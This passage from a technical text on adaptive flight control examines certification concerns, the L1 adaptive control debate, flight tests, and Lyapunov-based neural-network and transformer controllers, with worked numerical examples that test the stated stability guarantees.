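Jacklin, of NASA, reported in 2008 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified no adaptive flight controllers for civil airspace except those using gain scheduling. He objected that Lyapunov proofs do not guarantee how fast learning converges, provide no equivalent of the stability margins engineers use for fixed controllers, and guarantee nothing once damage changes the plant. The last objection is too broad, because the classical proof allows unknown parameters and can be applied again after those parameters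 jump, provided the damaged plant still satisfies the matching condition. But damage that removes an actuator or introduces a new delay may violate that condition or another premise of the proof.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a research report for the FAA that does not constitute agency policy, recommends that developers state the assumptions behind stability, validate them, monitor them during operation and specify what the system does when one fails. It also recommends limiting the range of learned parameters and preventing adaptation to noise when the signals contain too little information.

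The two reports differ on where most of the evidence should come from. Jacklin considers realistic simulation the most likely alternative to Lyapunov analysis. Wilkinson and colleagues want greater reliance on mathematical analysis because tests cannot cover all the parameter values a controller might learn. Slow drift is a reason to favour their view. In the lagged loop, instability takes 78 minutes to appear, so a ten-minute simulation would miss it, although a proof that omitted the lags would miss it too.

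Another option is to make safety depend less on the adaptive controller. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes a monitor that evaluates a Lyapunov function and hands control to a certified controller when the state reaches a set boundary. The monitor can use a Lyapunov function for the certified controller, one that depends only on measured states, but it cannot use the V from the adaptive proof because that V contains the unknown k*.

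In the running example with |u| limited to 5 and d to 0.5, a certified controller can bring x back from 4, but not from 4.6. The monitor must therefore act well inside the adaptive controller's guaranteed ball. If damage raised a from 1 to 1.2, even recovery from 4 would be impossible. For a damaged aircraft, Rushby proposes removing the boundary and letting the adaptive controller act freely. This requires deciding reliably that damage has occurred, and Rushby considers an automatic switchover impossible to certify.

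## L1 adaptive control

Ultimate boundedness does not limit the errors before they enter the final ball, but those first moments matter most for an aircraft that has just lost a control surface. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021) puts the critical period for control action at two to four seconds after a failure begins. To adapt that quickly, a controller needs a high adaptation gain. L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan developed in the 2000s, runs the adaptive law at a very high gain and places a low-pass filter between the estimate and the actuator.

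### The cost of a high adaptation gain

Suppose the running example has settled with r = 1 and k̂ = 3, and the adaptation gain γ is 10,000. Then a jumps from 1 to 2, so the ideal gain becomes 4. The Lyapunov bound guarantees that the tracking error never exceeds 0.01. But k̂ overshoots to nearly 5 and then oscillates around 4 about 16 times per second, and the oscillation takes about a second to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Since x stays close to 1, the input u = 2 − k̂x swings between about −1 and −3 at the same rate. An actuator with a lag of a tenth of a second cannot follow such a signal, and two such lags make the loop unstable.

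Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) report in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers on US Air Force and Boeing flight tests in the late 1990s dealt with this by scheduling the adaptation gain itself. The engineers used large numbers of random simulations to find the best gain for each flight condition, which brought back much of the work that adaptation was supposed to save.

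### Predictor, estimator and filter

L1 control starts by writing the plant as the reference model plus an unknown part. Without a disturbance, the running example is

x' = −2x + (u + k*x), with k* = 3.

The controller runs a state predictor, a copy of this equation that uses the current estimate:

x̂' = −2x̂ + u + k̂x.

The prediction error p = x − x̂ obeys p' = −2p − k̃x, which is the equation the tracking error obeyed before. The adaptive law is therefore the familiar one with p in place of e,

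k̂' = γxp,

with projection to keep k̂ within known limits. If the predictor starts at the measured state, the Lyapunov function gives |p| ≤ |k̃(0)|/√γ at all times.

The input u has dropped out of this argument, because the plant and the predictor receive the same u. The bound on p would hold even with no control at all, while x and x̂ grew together. A designer can therefore change the control law without disturbing the proof that the estimator works. With the usual law u = 2r − k̂x, the predictor's equation reduces to the reference model, and the whole scheme is classical adaptive control in another notation. L1 control instead uses

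u = C(s)(2r − k̂x), with C(s) = ω/(s + ω),

where s is the variable of the Laplace transform. In terms of time, u' = −ω(u − 2r + k̂x), so u follows the classical control signal with a lag of 1/ω. The filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. In the example with the jump, a filter with ω = 10 would reduce the 16-cycle oscillation in the input to about a tenth of its size. The estimate k̂ still oscillates, but inside the computer.

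The version for several states also estimates a disturbance and the input gain. It requires known bounds on all the unknown quantities and on how fast they vary.

### The norm condition

A filtered input cannot cancel k*x completely. If the controller knew k*, the state would still obey

x_ref = H(s)C(s)2r + H(s)(1 − C(s))k*x_ref,

where H(s) = 1/(s + 2) is the response of the reference model to its input. Hovakimyan and colleagues call this the L1 reference system. Its last term feeds the uncancelled part of the uncertainty back into the state, and that feedback can be unstable.

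The L1 norm of a stable system is the integral of the absolute value of its impulse response g(t):

‖G‖ = ∫|g(t)| dt, from zero to infinity.

It is the largest possible ratio between the peak of the output and the peak of the input, for a system that starts at rest. If L is a known bound on |k*|, the stability condition is

‖H(s)(1 − C(s))‖ L < 1.

If x_ref peaks at M, the feedback term can contribute at most ‖H(1 − C)‖LM to that peak. When ‖H(1 − C)‖L is below 1, the rest must come from the command, so a bounded command limits M.

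For the running example with L = 3 and ω = 10, the impulse response of H(1 − C) is 1.25e^(−10t) − 0.25e^(−2t). It is positive for the first 0.2 seconds and negative afterwards, and each part has an area of about 0.067. The norm is therefore 0.134. Multiplying it by L gives 0.40, so the condition holds. If the system starts from rest and the command is no larger than 1, x_ref cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.40), or about 1.7. With ω = 1, the impulse response is 2e^(−2t) − e^(−t) and the norm is 0.5. The product is then 1.5, so the condition fails.

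The norm condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the example, the reference system is stable whenever both roots of s² + (ω − 1)s + 2ω have negative real parts, which requires only ω > 1, while the norm condition requires ω to be above about 2.4. For any known L, a filter with enough bandwidth satisfies the condition, because the norm shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω.

### What the transient bounds compare

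The real loop differs from the reference system because k̂ is not k*. Hovakimyan and colleagues prove that this difference is at most a constant divided by √γ, from the first moment on, for both the state and the input. In the running example with ω = 10 and all gains limited to 3, their formulas give

|x − x_ref| ≤ 8.4/√γ and |u − u_ref| ≤ 133/√γ.

At γ = 10,000 the state stays within 0.084 of the reference, and the input within 1.33. The constant for the input contains the norm of C(s)(s + 2), which is 18 at ω = 10 and grows with ω. Without a filter this norm is infinite, so the argument gives no bound on the input.

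These bounds are much more informative than an ultimate bound of 4.6, but they do not measure the distance to the reference model. With ω = 10, the reference system responds to the command as 20/((s + 4)(s + 5)), whereas the reference model responds as 2/(s + 2). After a step in the command, x_ref lags behind the model by up to 0.11, then runs ahead of it by up to 0.07. The reference system also depends on the unknown plant. If a were −5 instead of 1, the reference system's slowest component would decay at a rate of 1.5 instead of 4.

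The difference never goes away if the command keeps changing. The command sin t leaves an error of amplitude 0.06 relative to the model, and sin 5t leaves 0.21, where the model's own amplitude is only 0.37. A higher adaptation gain does not reduce these errors, since it only brings the plant closer to x_ref. With an ideal plant, the classical law would eliminate both errors. Hovakimyan and colleagues accept the difference as the realistic goal because no controller can cancel uncertainty at frequencies its actuators cannot reach.

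### Delay and gain margins

Hovakimyan and colleagues analyse the filter's effect on robustness using a plant x' = −x + u + σ, in which the only unknown is a disturbance σ. This makes the loop linear, so engineers can calculate how much extra delay it tolerates. Without the filter, the loop tolerates a delay of about 1/γ when the adaptation gain γ is large, or 0.01 seconds at γ = 100 and 0.001 at γ = 1,000. With the filter, the tolerance approaches π/(2ω) as γ rises, which is 0.157 seconds for ω = 10. In this example, the filter separates the speed of estimation from the tolerance to delay.

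The filter makes the loop less tolerant of errors in the actuator's strength. The unfiltered loop tolerates any increase, but with the filter the tolerance falls as γ rises and settles at 6 decibels, a factor of two, in the case the paper plots. The paper's equations give the general limit as a factor of 1 + 1/ω, so the plotted case has ω = 1. With ω = 10, an actuator about 10% stronger than the predictor assumes would destabilize a very fast estimator. The full design also estimates the actuator's strength, which addresses this error if it is constant or changes slowly.

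### A fixed controller in disguise

Ortega and Panteley attacked the scheme with a short piece of algebra. Their theorem appears in Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, and applies to linear plants with measured states. In the running example, the filtered law is

u' = −ω(u + 3x − 2r) − ωk̃x.

The plant's equation says that u + 3x equals x' + 2x. Substituting this and integrating gives, apart from a constant set by the initial state,

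u = −ωx + 2ω∫(r − x) dt − ω∫k̃x dt.

The first two terms form a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a multiple of the measured state to a multiple of the accumulated error. With ω = 10, its gains are 10 and 20. These gains do not depend on a or k*, and only the last term involves adaptation.

Any adaptive controller of this kind can be written as a fixed controller plus a term in the parameter error. In the classical scheme, the fixed part is u = −3x + 2r, which requires knowing k*. The L1 filter makes the fixed part a PI controller that can be built without that knowledge. Ortega and Panteley prove that if all signals stay bounded, k̃x tends to zero and the L1 controller converges to this PI controller. They also prove that if the PI controller fails to stabilize the plant, the L1 controller fails too.

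They also state that the PI controller stabilizes the plant for all ω above some threshold. This threshold depends on the plant, although their wording suggests otherwise. In the running example, ω must exceed a, so no single value of ω works for every a. In *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?*, Ortega and Panteley (2014) extend the result to controllers that measure only the output.

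The fixed controller makes it easy to check the effect of neglected dynamics. With the two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds back in the running example, the loop with the PI controller is stable only for ω between about 2.0 and 7.9.

| ω | Norm times L | Response of the reference system to a step | PI loop with two actuator lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Oscillates forever | Unstable |
| 3 | 0.89 | Overshoots by 25% | Stable |
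| 5 | 0.65 | Overshoots by 8% | Stable |
| 10 | 0.40 | No overshoot | Unstable |

The filter that comfortably meets the norm condition is too fast for the actuator. A designer must therefore know the actuator well enough to set an upper limit on ω, just as the projection limit on k̂ had to allow for the same lags. Hovakimyan and colleagues warn that a wide filter amounts to high-gain control and tolerates less delay.

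### The dispute over usefulness

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, conclude that designers should drop the estimator. They also object that the norm condition is stricter than the PI controller needs, which the running example confirms with thresholds of 2.4 and 1. They add that an unstable plant needs a wide filter, which conflicts with the advice to keep the filter narrow for robustness, and that the transient bounds assume the predictor starts exactly at the plant's state, which sensor noise prevents. They attribute the scheme's practical successes to the known strengths of PI control, which rejects constant disturbances and tracks constant commands.

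Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, studied a simple plant with measured states and found that inserting the filter worsens the bounds on both performance and robustness. They add that very high adaptation gains reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics and make the equations stiff, so a computer needs tiny time steps to solve them.

This appears to conflict with the delay calculation above because the two sides start from different adaptation gains. Without a filter and with γ = 1, Hovakimyan and colleagues' simplified loop tolerates a delay of 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.157 seconds with a fast estimator and ω = 10, but it responds to disturbances much more slowly. The filter addresses problems caused by high adaptation gains, so a designer who accepts slow adaptation needs it less.

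Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois called the theoretical claims in Ioannou and colleagues' paper "plainly wrong", said the same of similar claims by Ortega and Panteley, and posted rebuttals to both. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the relation to PI control differently. For a known linear plant with an unknown disturbance, a PI controller becomes an L1 controller if it integrates the prediction error instead of the tracking error and the filter is added. The filter then sets the trade-off between performance and robustness, which the integral gain sets in an ordinary PI controller. The integral gain in the L1 controller can be as high as the computer allows, which lets the controller follow rapid changes.

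Proponents and critics of L1 adaptive control agree on more of the mathematics than their tone suggests. In 2011, Hovakimyan and colleagues, who are among the proponents, derived a form of the reference controller with no unknown parameters and presented it as a bridge between adaptive and robust control. Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014), in *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, concede that when the controller adapts only to a disturbance, the loop is linear and "adaptive" may be the wrong word. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2015), in *Comments on 'comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers'*, still called the claim to a new architecture specious.

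The identity between the two control signals, the convergence to the PI controller under bounded signals, and the 1/√γ bounds under their stated conditions are all theorems, but the claim that adaptation is "unnecessary" is a judgement. The convergence theorem describes only the controller's eventual behaviour, and the term in k̃x affects the response until then. But advocates of L1 control recommend a high adaptation gain precisely to make that effect small, and the smaller it is, the closer the whole scheme comes to a fixed linear controller. For linear plants like the running example, L1 control therefore has to be justified as a good way to design such a controller.

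*Analysis of Linear L1 Adaptive Control Architectures for Aerospace Applications* (Pettersson, Åström and colleagues, 2012) examines a version of L1 adaptive control that updates its estimate once per sampling period, and shows that it is linear as long as the projection limits are inactive. The study was part of the aircraft maker Saab's assessment of whether adaptive control could improve its products. On a model of a fighter jet, the controller suppressed input disturbances much better than ordinary state feedback with an integral term, but passed more sensor noise to the control surfaces. Increasing the filter's bandwidth strengthened both effects. Pettersson and colleagues found the method a straightforward, structured way to design a suitable controller, and noted that the predictor can include actuator limits and other nonlinearities, which the linear equivalent leaves out.

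Choosing the filter remains a weak point. The norm condition makes finding the best filter a non-convex optimization problem, which University of Illinois researchers list as an open question.

### Tests in flight

In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) tested the Rohrs example in flight. The team included Lena Valavani, who had worked on the original simulations. They used a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot and added an adaptive loop that corrected the turn-rate command sent to the autopilot. Software inserted artificial dynamics between the aircraft's response and the adaptive loop. These dynamics were harsher than in the original example, with a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second, inside the range where the aircraft itself responds.

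| Design choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth of the reference model | 1.5 radians per second |
| Bandwidth of the filter | 0.6 radians per second |
| Adaptation gain | 30,000 |
| Largest L for which the norm condition holds | 0.9 |
| Tolerated delay in simulation | 0.15 seconds |

The team tuned a classical adaptive controller to tolerate the same delay and to track slow commands about equally well. In simulations that included the real flight hardware, the classical controller followed commands at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second it burst for about 20 seconds, commanding turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second, and at 1.6 radians per second its parameters drifted until the loop became unstable. With e-modification it remained stable but tracked poorly even at low frequencies. The L1 controller tracked the slowest command precisely and stayed well behaved at the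 others, though its accuracy fell as the command frequency rose beyond the filter's bandwidth. Dobrokhodov and colleagues report that the flights confirmed the L1 controller's stability and predictable response.

The experiment shows that a filtered controller can tolerate dynamics that a classical adaptive one cannot. It is poor evidence for adaptation itself, because the L1 controller adapted only an estimate of the disturbance at the input, the case that Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström hesitate to call adaptive, and was not compared with the fixed linear controller that it approximates. At the slowest command the L1 loop contributed almost nothing, because the autopilot already tracked well on its own. Earlier flights by the same team gave stronger evidence for adding the loop. With an aileron or the rudder locked in place, the aircraft recovered quickly with the L1 loop but would have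 become unstable with the autopilot alone.

The design also illustrates Ioannou and colleagues' warning about stiffness. With these settings, the estimator's natural frequency is about 212 radians per second. The flight computer solved the equations in 10-millisecond steps with a third-order method, which is stable only up to about 173 radians per second for a lightly damped oscillation. The team chose that step for numerical stability, but on these figures the estimate would bounce between its projection limits, and the filter would pass on little more than the estimate's average. Ortega and Panteley describe this behaviour at very high gains. Hovakimyan's group nevertheless advises, in the University of Illinois' *L1 Adaptive Control Tutorials*, "Always select the adaptation gain as high as your CPU permits."

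NASA's AirSTAR programme flew an L1 controller on a subscale model of a transport aircraft. According to the University of Illinois group, the flights went beyond the stall, and the speed fell from 80 to 40 knots. Halving the speed cuts the dynamic pressure to a quarter, so the control surfaces lose roughly three quarters of their effect even before the stall disturbs the airflow. The controller used one set of design parameters throughout, with no gain scheduling or baseline controller, and the pilot could still fly the assigned tasks. This test was more demanding than the Rohrs flights because the aircraft's own dynamics changed. However, the account comes from the method's developers, who do not say how a well-designed fixed controller would have performed.

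L1 control has also flown on a full-size aircraft with a pilot on board, Calspan's research Learjet. *Robust Adaptive Control of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Unmatched Uncertainties* (Zhao, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) cites the Learjet work alongside AirSTAR as verification of the method.

### Later versions and learned controllers

Zhao and colleagues let the desired behaviour vary with the flight condition, since pilots usually want a faster response at high speed. Their controller adds an L1 signal to a baseline feedback law. Its estimator has no adaptation gain and updates once per sampling period. A shorter period tightens the transient bounds, even if the predictor starts with an error. This resolves one of Ortega and Panteley's objections for this version. The design also reduces the effect of unmatched uncertainty on chosen outputs. The proof requires a bound on how fast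 the uncertainty changes with the state and with time. Zhao and colleagues tested the controller in simulations of an F-16.

In *Design and implementation of an L1 adaptive proportional output feedback controller*, Bagati, Souanef and Whidborne (2024) simplified the L1 controller by replacing its integrating adaptive law with a proportional one. They tested it on a wing section that pitches in a wind tunnel.

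The baseline controller in such a design can also come from machine learning. Hovakimyan's publications in Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) include a 2022 paper on using L1 control to make reinforcement-learning policies more robust. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Adding an L1 loop does not change the policy's weights. The predictor uses the nominal model to compute how the plant should respond to the policy's commands, and the filtered correction cancels the slow part of any deviation.

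In the running example, suppose a policy learned to fly a simulated plant with a = −2, and the real plant has a = 1. The L1 predictor treats the difference, 3x, as uncertainty, and with a suitable filter the real plant responds to the policy approximately as the simulated one did. The norm condition must hold for a difference of this size, and if the policy uses state feedback, the stability calculation must also include the policy's gain. Even when the L1 loop works as designed, a policy that steers the simulated plant into a dangerous state will steer the real one there too.

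## Neural networks with approximation error on a compact set

Linear parameterization assumes that the designer knows the functions in φ and lacks only their coefficients. For an aircraft beyond the stall or a damaged wing, nobody may have written those functions down. A neural network can supply them. The designer then assumes that the unknown part of the plant satisfies

f(x) = W*ᵀφ(x) + ε(x),

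where φ contains the network's functions, W* its ideal weights, and ε the approximation error that remains. Universal approximation theorems justify this for many kinds of network. For any continuous f and any tolerance, a large enough network keeps |ε| below the tolerance on a given compact set, a closed and bounded region of states. The theorems provide neither the size nor the weights, and they say nothing about states outside the set.

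Let the running plant become x' = f(x) + u, with the same reference model and the controller u = −2x + 2r − Ŵᵀφ(x). The tracking error follows

e' = −2e − W̃ᵀφ(x) + ε(x),

and the law Ŵ' = γφ(x)e leaves V' = −2e² + eε(x). The approximation error thus acts like the disturbance d. Inside the set the earlier results on disturbances carry over: the weights can drift, projection or leakage can confine them, and the tracking error ends up in a ball instead of at zero. Outside the set, ε may be arbitrarily large.

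### Radial basis functions

The simplest suitable network is a sum of bumps, each a Gaussian radial basis function multiplied by a height. The function has the value 1 at its centre c and falls off as exp(−|x − c|²/(2s²)), where s is its width. If the designer fixes the centres and widths, only the heights are unknown, and the network is linear in them. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian*, Matsuno and Cheah (2025) credit Sanner and Slotine's 1992 paper, *Gaussian Networks for Direct Adaptive Control*, with the pioneering stability proof for such a network.

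Suppose f(x) = x³, and the designer places nine Gaussians of width 0.5 at intervals of 0.5 from −2 to 2. Some set of weights reproduces x³ exactly at all nine centres and keeps the error below 0.7 between them. Beyond the last centre, the Gaussians decay towards zero while x³ keeps growing. With r = 0 and the weights fixed at these values, the plant returns to the neighbourhood of zero if it starts at 2.2, but escapes to infinity in about 0.11 units of time if it starts at 2.5.

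### The apparent circle

The proof seems circular because the bound on ε holds only while the state stays in the compact set, and the state stays there only if ε is bounded.

A restricted set of starting states breaks the circle. In the cubic example, the weights above form a vector of length 17.4. If projection keeps Ŵ within a ball of radius 20, |W̃| never exceeds 40. As long as |x| ≤ 2,

V' ≤ −2V + 1600/γ + 0.7²/4.

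To leave the set, the state must first reach |x| = 2, where V is at least 2. Until it does, the bound on ε holds, so V cannot rise above the larger of its starting value and half the constant in the inequality. If both are below 2, the state never reaches the edge and stays in the set. The starting value is small enough if x(0)² + 1600/γ < 4. The requirement on the constant is a gain condition, which here means that γ must exceed about 413. The proof covers every start within 1.73 of zero when γ = 1,600, but none when γ = 100. A high adaptation gain causes the problems with actuator lags and noise described earlier, and a nonzero command uses up part of the set because the state has to follow it.

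*Nonlinear Flight Control in the Presence of Structural Changes and External Disturbances*, by Stepanyan and Kurdila, is an example of how easily this step goes wrong. They use Gaussian networks in a controller for an unmanned aircraft and give a proof that the errors stay bounded and tend to zero. They assume throughout the proof that the approximation error is bounded. At the end they argue that because the states remain bounded, a compact set can be chosen large enough to contain them, "which validates the NN approximation". But the approximation error is generally larger on a larger set, which loosens the bound on the states and may require a still larger set. They would need to show that some set contains the states when the bound on the states is computed from the approximation error on that same set. They also claim in the theorem that the signals are globally bounded, although the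 proof restricts the initial errors.

Sanner and Slotine instead added a second controller for states outside the set. As the state leaves the normal operating region, their design gradually replaces the network with a sliding-mode term, whose input is large enough to push the state back even in the worst case. In the cubic example, suppose the designer knows only that |f(x)| is at most 2|x|³. Outside the set, the controller can use u = −2x − 2x³, which makes |x| shrink at least as fast as it would under x' = −2x for any f within that limit. The proof no longer needs to restrict the starting state, but it requires a known limit on f everywhere and an actuator strong enough to counter the largest f that limit allows. At x = 3 the input is −60, whereas −33 would be enough to give x' = −2x with the true f.

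### The number of basis functions

Nine Gaussians cover one dimension at this spacing. A regular lattice in n dimensions needs 9ⁿ of them, which is 81 for two states, 729 for three and 531,441 for six. In Stepanyan and Kurdila's airspeed controller, the unknown function depends on 12 quantities, six states and their rates of change. A lattice with nine centres per quantity would need about 282 billion basis functions.

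A plant usually visits only a small part of such a region. *Variable Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Kadirkamanathan and Billings, 1999) therefore describes a controller that adds and removes Gaussians while it runs. Another option is to change the shape of the network's functions by adapting the weights inside them, but the parameterization is then no longer linear.

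### Adapting the hidden layers

A network with one hidden layer computes f̂ = Ŵᵀσ(V̂ᵀx), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh and both weight matrices adapt. Because V̂ is inside σ, the parameter error no longer factors out. Lewis, Jagannathan and Yesildirek (1999) treat this problem in the textbook *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, and Matsuno and Cheah credit Lewis's group with showing that a controller can update both layers stably.

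The usual proof expands the network in its weights. Write Φ(x, θ) for the network's output, with all the weights collected in θ, and Φ' for its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. Then

Φ(x, θ*) = Φ(x, θ̂) − Φ'(x, θ̂)θ̃ + R.

The middle term has the form required for the Lyapunov proof, with Φ' in place of φᵀ. The remainder R is the linearization error, and for smooth networks its size is at most c|θ̃|², where c depends on the region of states.

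R can be small or large for sin(θx), the function for which the tangent law went wrong earlier. Take θ* = 1 and x = 1, so that c = 1/2. At θ̂ = 1.2, the true value minus the estimate is −0.091, the tangent term is −0.072, and R is −0.018. At θ̂ = 5, the difference is 1.80 but the tangent term is −1.14, so R is 2.94 and outweighs the term that the adaptive law uses. The expansion leaves the tangent law's errors in place and treats them as a disturbance that the rest of the controller must withstand.

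With projection, |θ̃| never exceeds some K, so R is a disturbance bounded by cK² on the set of states. In the sine example, that bound is 8 for K = 4. With sigma-modification and no projection, the remainder contributes up to c|e|θ̃² to V' and the leakage contributes −σθ̃²/2. The leakage is therefore guaranteed to outweigh the remainder only while |e| is below σ/(2c), which is 0.01 for σ = 0.01 and c = 1/2. With e-modification, both terms are proportional to |e|, so a large enough leakage coefficient makes the leakage outweigh the remainder at any error within the set.

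### Deep networks

Later work extended the expansion to many layers. Starting in the 2020s, Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida, with Omkar Patil, derived laws that adapt all the weights of a deep network while the controller runs. A simpler variant adapts only the last layer in real time. Matsuno and Cheah object that one of the all-layer methods requires a convex set for the weights, which designers often lack when the plant is unknown. Their law uses e-modification and stops adapting when the error is within a chosen tolerance. They tested it on an industrial robot.

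Akbari, Patil and Dixon (2025), in *LyLA-Therm*, avoid part of this objection by choosing the weight set before defining the ideal weights. They define θ* as the member of that set that minimizes the squared approximation error over the compact set of states, plus a penalty on large weights. The ideal weights therefore lie in the set by definition, but a badly chosen set makes ε̄, the unknown bound on |ε|, larger. *LyLA-Therm* also adds random noise to the weight update, and the noise fades as the errors shrink. In simulations of a five-state plant, this cut the tracking error by up to 20.66% compared with the same controller without noise.

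A bounded weight error is weak evidence that the controller has found θ*. If a hidden unit computes w·max(0, vx), doubling w and halving v leaves its output unchanged, so the two settings fit any data equally well. Patil points out that such continuous symmetries can make the information matrix singular.

### The adaptive transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes its output from a sequence of inputs and decides through a mechanism called attention how much each part of the sequence should count. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, adapt every weight of a small transformer during flight, without training it beforehand. Their plant is

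dx = (f(x) + g₁(x)u)dt + g₂(x)Σ dω,

where ω is a source of continuous random noise, f and g₂ are unknown, and g₁ is known. The controller is

u = g₁⁺(x_d' − k_e e − Φ(ζ, θ̂)).

Here x_d is the desired trajectory, e = x − x_d, and g₁⁺ is a pseudo-inverse of g₁. The input ζ contains the last τ values of x, x_d and e. The transformer also receives its own last τ outputs. It must approximate f together with two terms that the noise adds to the Lyapunov calculation.

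The adaptive law is

θ̂' = proj(ΓΦ'ᵀe − Γσθ̂).

The first term has the same form as the update law k̂' = γxe, with the Jacobian in place of x. The second term is sigma-modification. The projection keeps the length of θ̂ at or below a chosen bound θ̄.

For N encoder and decoder layers, n states and a feedforward width of d_f, the number of weights is

p = 48Nn²τ + 8Nnτd_f + n²τ.

The network they flew had N = 1, τ = 20 and d_f = 5. The state has six entries, three positions and three velocities, so

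p = 34,560 + 4,800 + 720 = 40,080.

The number of weights grows with the square of the number of states, far more slowly than for a lattice of Gaussians. The weights were confined to a ball of radius θ̄ = 10, so the root-mean-square of the 40,080 weights could be at most about 0.05. The proof assumes that good weights exist inside this ball.

Let z contain the tracking error and all the weight errors. The remainder obeys |R| ≤ ρ₀(|ζ|)|θ̃|², where ρ₀(s) = a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive constants that the theorem takes as known. The expected rate of change of V then satisfies

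LV ≤ −(b₀ − ρ(|z|))|z|² + b₁.

The constant b₀ is the smaller of k_e/2 and σ/2. The function ρ comes from the remainder and increases with |z|. The constant b₁ is ε̄²/(2k_e) + σθ̄²/2 plus a term for the noise. To make V fall at a chosen rate b₂, the proof keeps z in a ball where ρ(|z|) ≤ b₀ − b₂. This breaks the circle in the same way as in the cubic example, and the corresponding gain condition is

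b₀ ≥ b₂ + ρ(√((α₂/α₁)(|z(0)|² + b₁/b₂))),

where α₁ and α₂ are constants for which α₁|z|² ≤ V ≤ α₂|z|².

We can check this condition with the gains used in flight, which were k_e = 0.8, Γ = 0.02 times the identity, and σ = 10⁻⁶. These give b₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 50. Even with no noise and a perfect network, b₁ is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Since b₂ must be smaller than b₀, b₁/b₂ exceeds 100, and so does the argument of ρ, however small the initial error is. The condition therefore requires ρ(100) < 5 × 10⁻⁷, and hence a₀ < 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the transformer would have to be almost exactly linear in its weights. The corresponding constant in the sine example was 0.5.

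If the condition did hold, the theorem would state that from time t on, |z| stays within √(λ/α₁) with probability at least 1 − ϑ, where

ϑ = V(0)/(α₁ρ⁻¹(b₀ − b₂)²) + (V(0)/λ)exp(−b₂t/α₂) + α₂b₁/(λb₂).

The first term covers the risk that z leaves the ball in which the analysis is valid. The second decays with time, but its time constant is more than three years at the gains used in flight. The third shrinks as the radius grows, so a smaller radius means a lower guaranteed probability. At a radius of 100 the third term is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The radius must exceed 316 to bring that term down to 0.1, while the whole figure-eight that the aircraft flew was 15 metres long.

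The lemma behind this probability is also too strong as stated. It bounds the chance that V ever exceeds a level λ. Take x' = −x with white noise of unit strength, starting at zero, and V = x²/2. For a level of 10, the lemma gives a probability of at most 2.5%, but the true probability is 1 because persistent noise will eventually push V past any level. A bound of this form can hold at each single moment, but that is a weaker guarantee for an aircraft that has to stay in its airspace throughout a flight.

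Akbari and colleagues assume several other premises without checking them:

| Premise | Difficulty in the flown system |
|---|---|
| g₁ has full row rank | This needs at least as many inputs as states, but the controller sends three velocity commands for six states. With positions alone as the state, the rank condition could hold and p would be 11,220 |
| The remainder is at most quadratic in θ̃ | The network uses max(0, x), whose slope jumps at zero |
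| ε stays below some ε̄ on the set | Nobody measured ε̄ for a network of this size |
| The law runs in continuous time | The flight computer sent commands about 20 times per second |

The second premise, a quadratic bound on the remainder, fails even for one unit. Suppose the output is max(0, θx), with x = 1, θ̂ = −δ and θ* = δ, where δ > 0. The derivative at θ̂ is zero, so the remainder is the full difference between the two outputs, δ. The quadratic bound is 4cδ², which is smaller than δ whenever δ is below 1/(4c). *LyLA-Therm* assumes bounded second derivatives, so it relies on smooth substitutes for this function.

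### The quadrotor flight

The aircraft was a Freefly Astro quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 8.7 kilograms. It flew the figure-eight outdoors at a height of 2.5 metres for 240 seconds, or 5.7 laps. The tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres, settled within about ten seconds, and then mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The root-mean-square error over the flight was 0.2175 metres.

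The flight by Akbari and colleagues shows that a computer can adapt a transformer's weights in real time on an aircraft without losing control of it, which was not obvious beforehand. They say that the flight also validates the guarantee, but an error of 0.2 metres cannot confirm a bound of more than 100, and there was no comparison flight with the transformer switched off. The controller sent velocity commands to a commercial autopilot, which did the fast stabilizing. With k_e = 0.8 and no network, the loop would have the same 0.2175-metre error if the autopilot missed its commanded velocity by a steady 0.17 metres per second, about 12% of the top speed along the path. At these gains, the leakage shrinks the weights by only about five parts in a million over the whole flight.

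### Stored data and neural ODEs

Concurrent learning extends to networks if Jacobians Φ'(x_j, θ̂) replace the stored regressors φ_j. Hart, Patil and colleagues published such a law for deep networks in 2025. The Jacobians change as the weights do, so stored points that satisfy the rank condition now may fail it later. As before, the law needs estimates of the state derivative.

*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) removes the need for the derivative. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), the network gives the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver turns it into a predicted trajectory. The paper's method, NODE-CL, stores 0.05-second segments of measured motion. At every update, it predicts each segment from its starting state and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch with the measurements. The central theorem shows that the gradient of this mismatch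 has the structure a Lyapunov proof needs: a positive semidefinite matrix times the parameter error, plus a remainder with explicit bounds.

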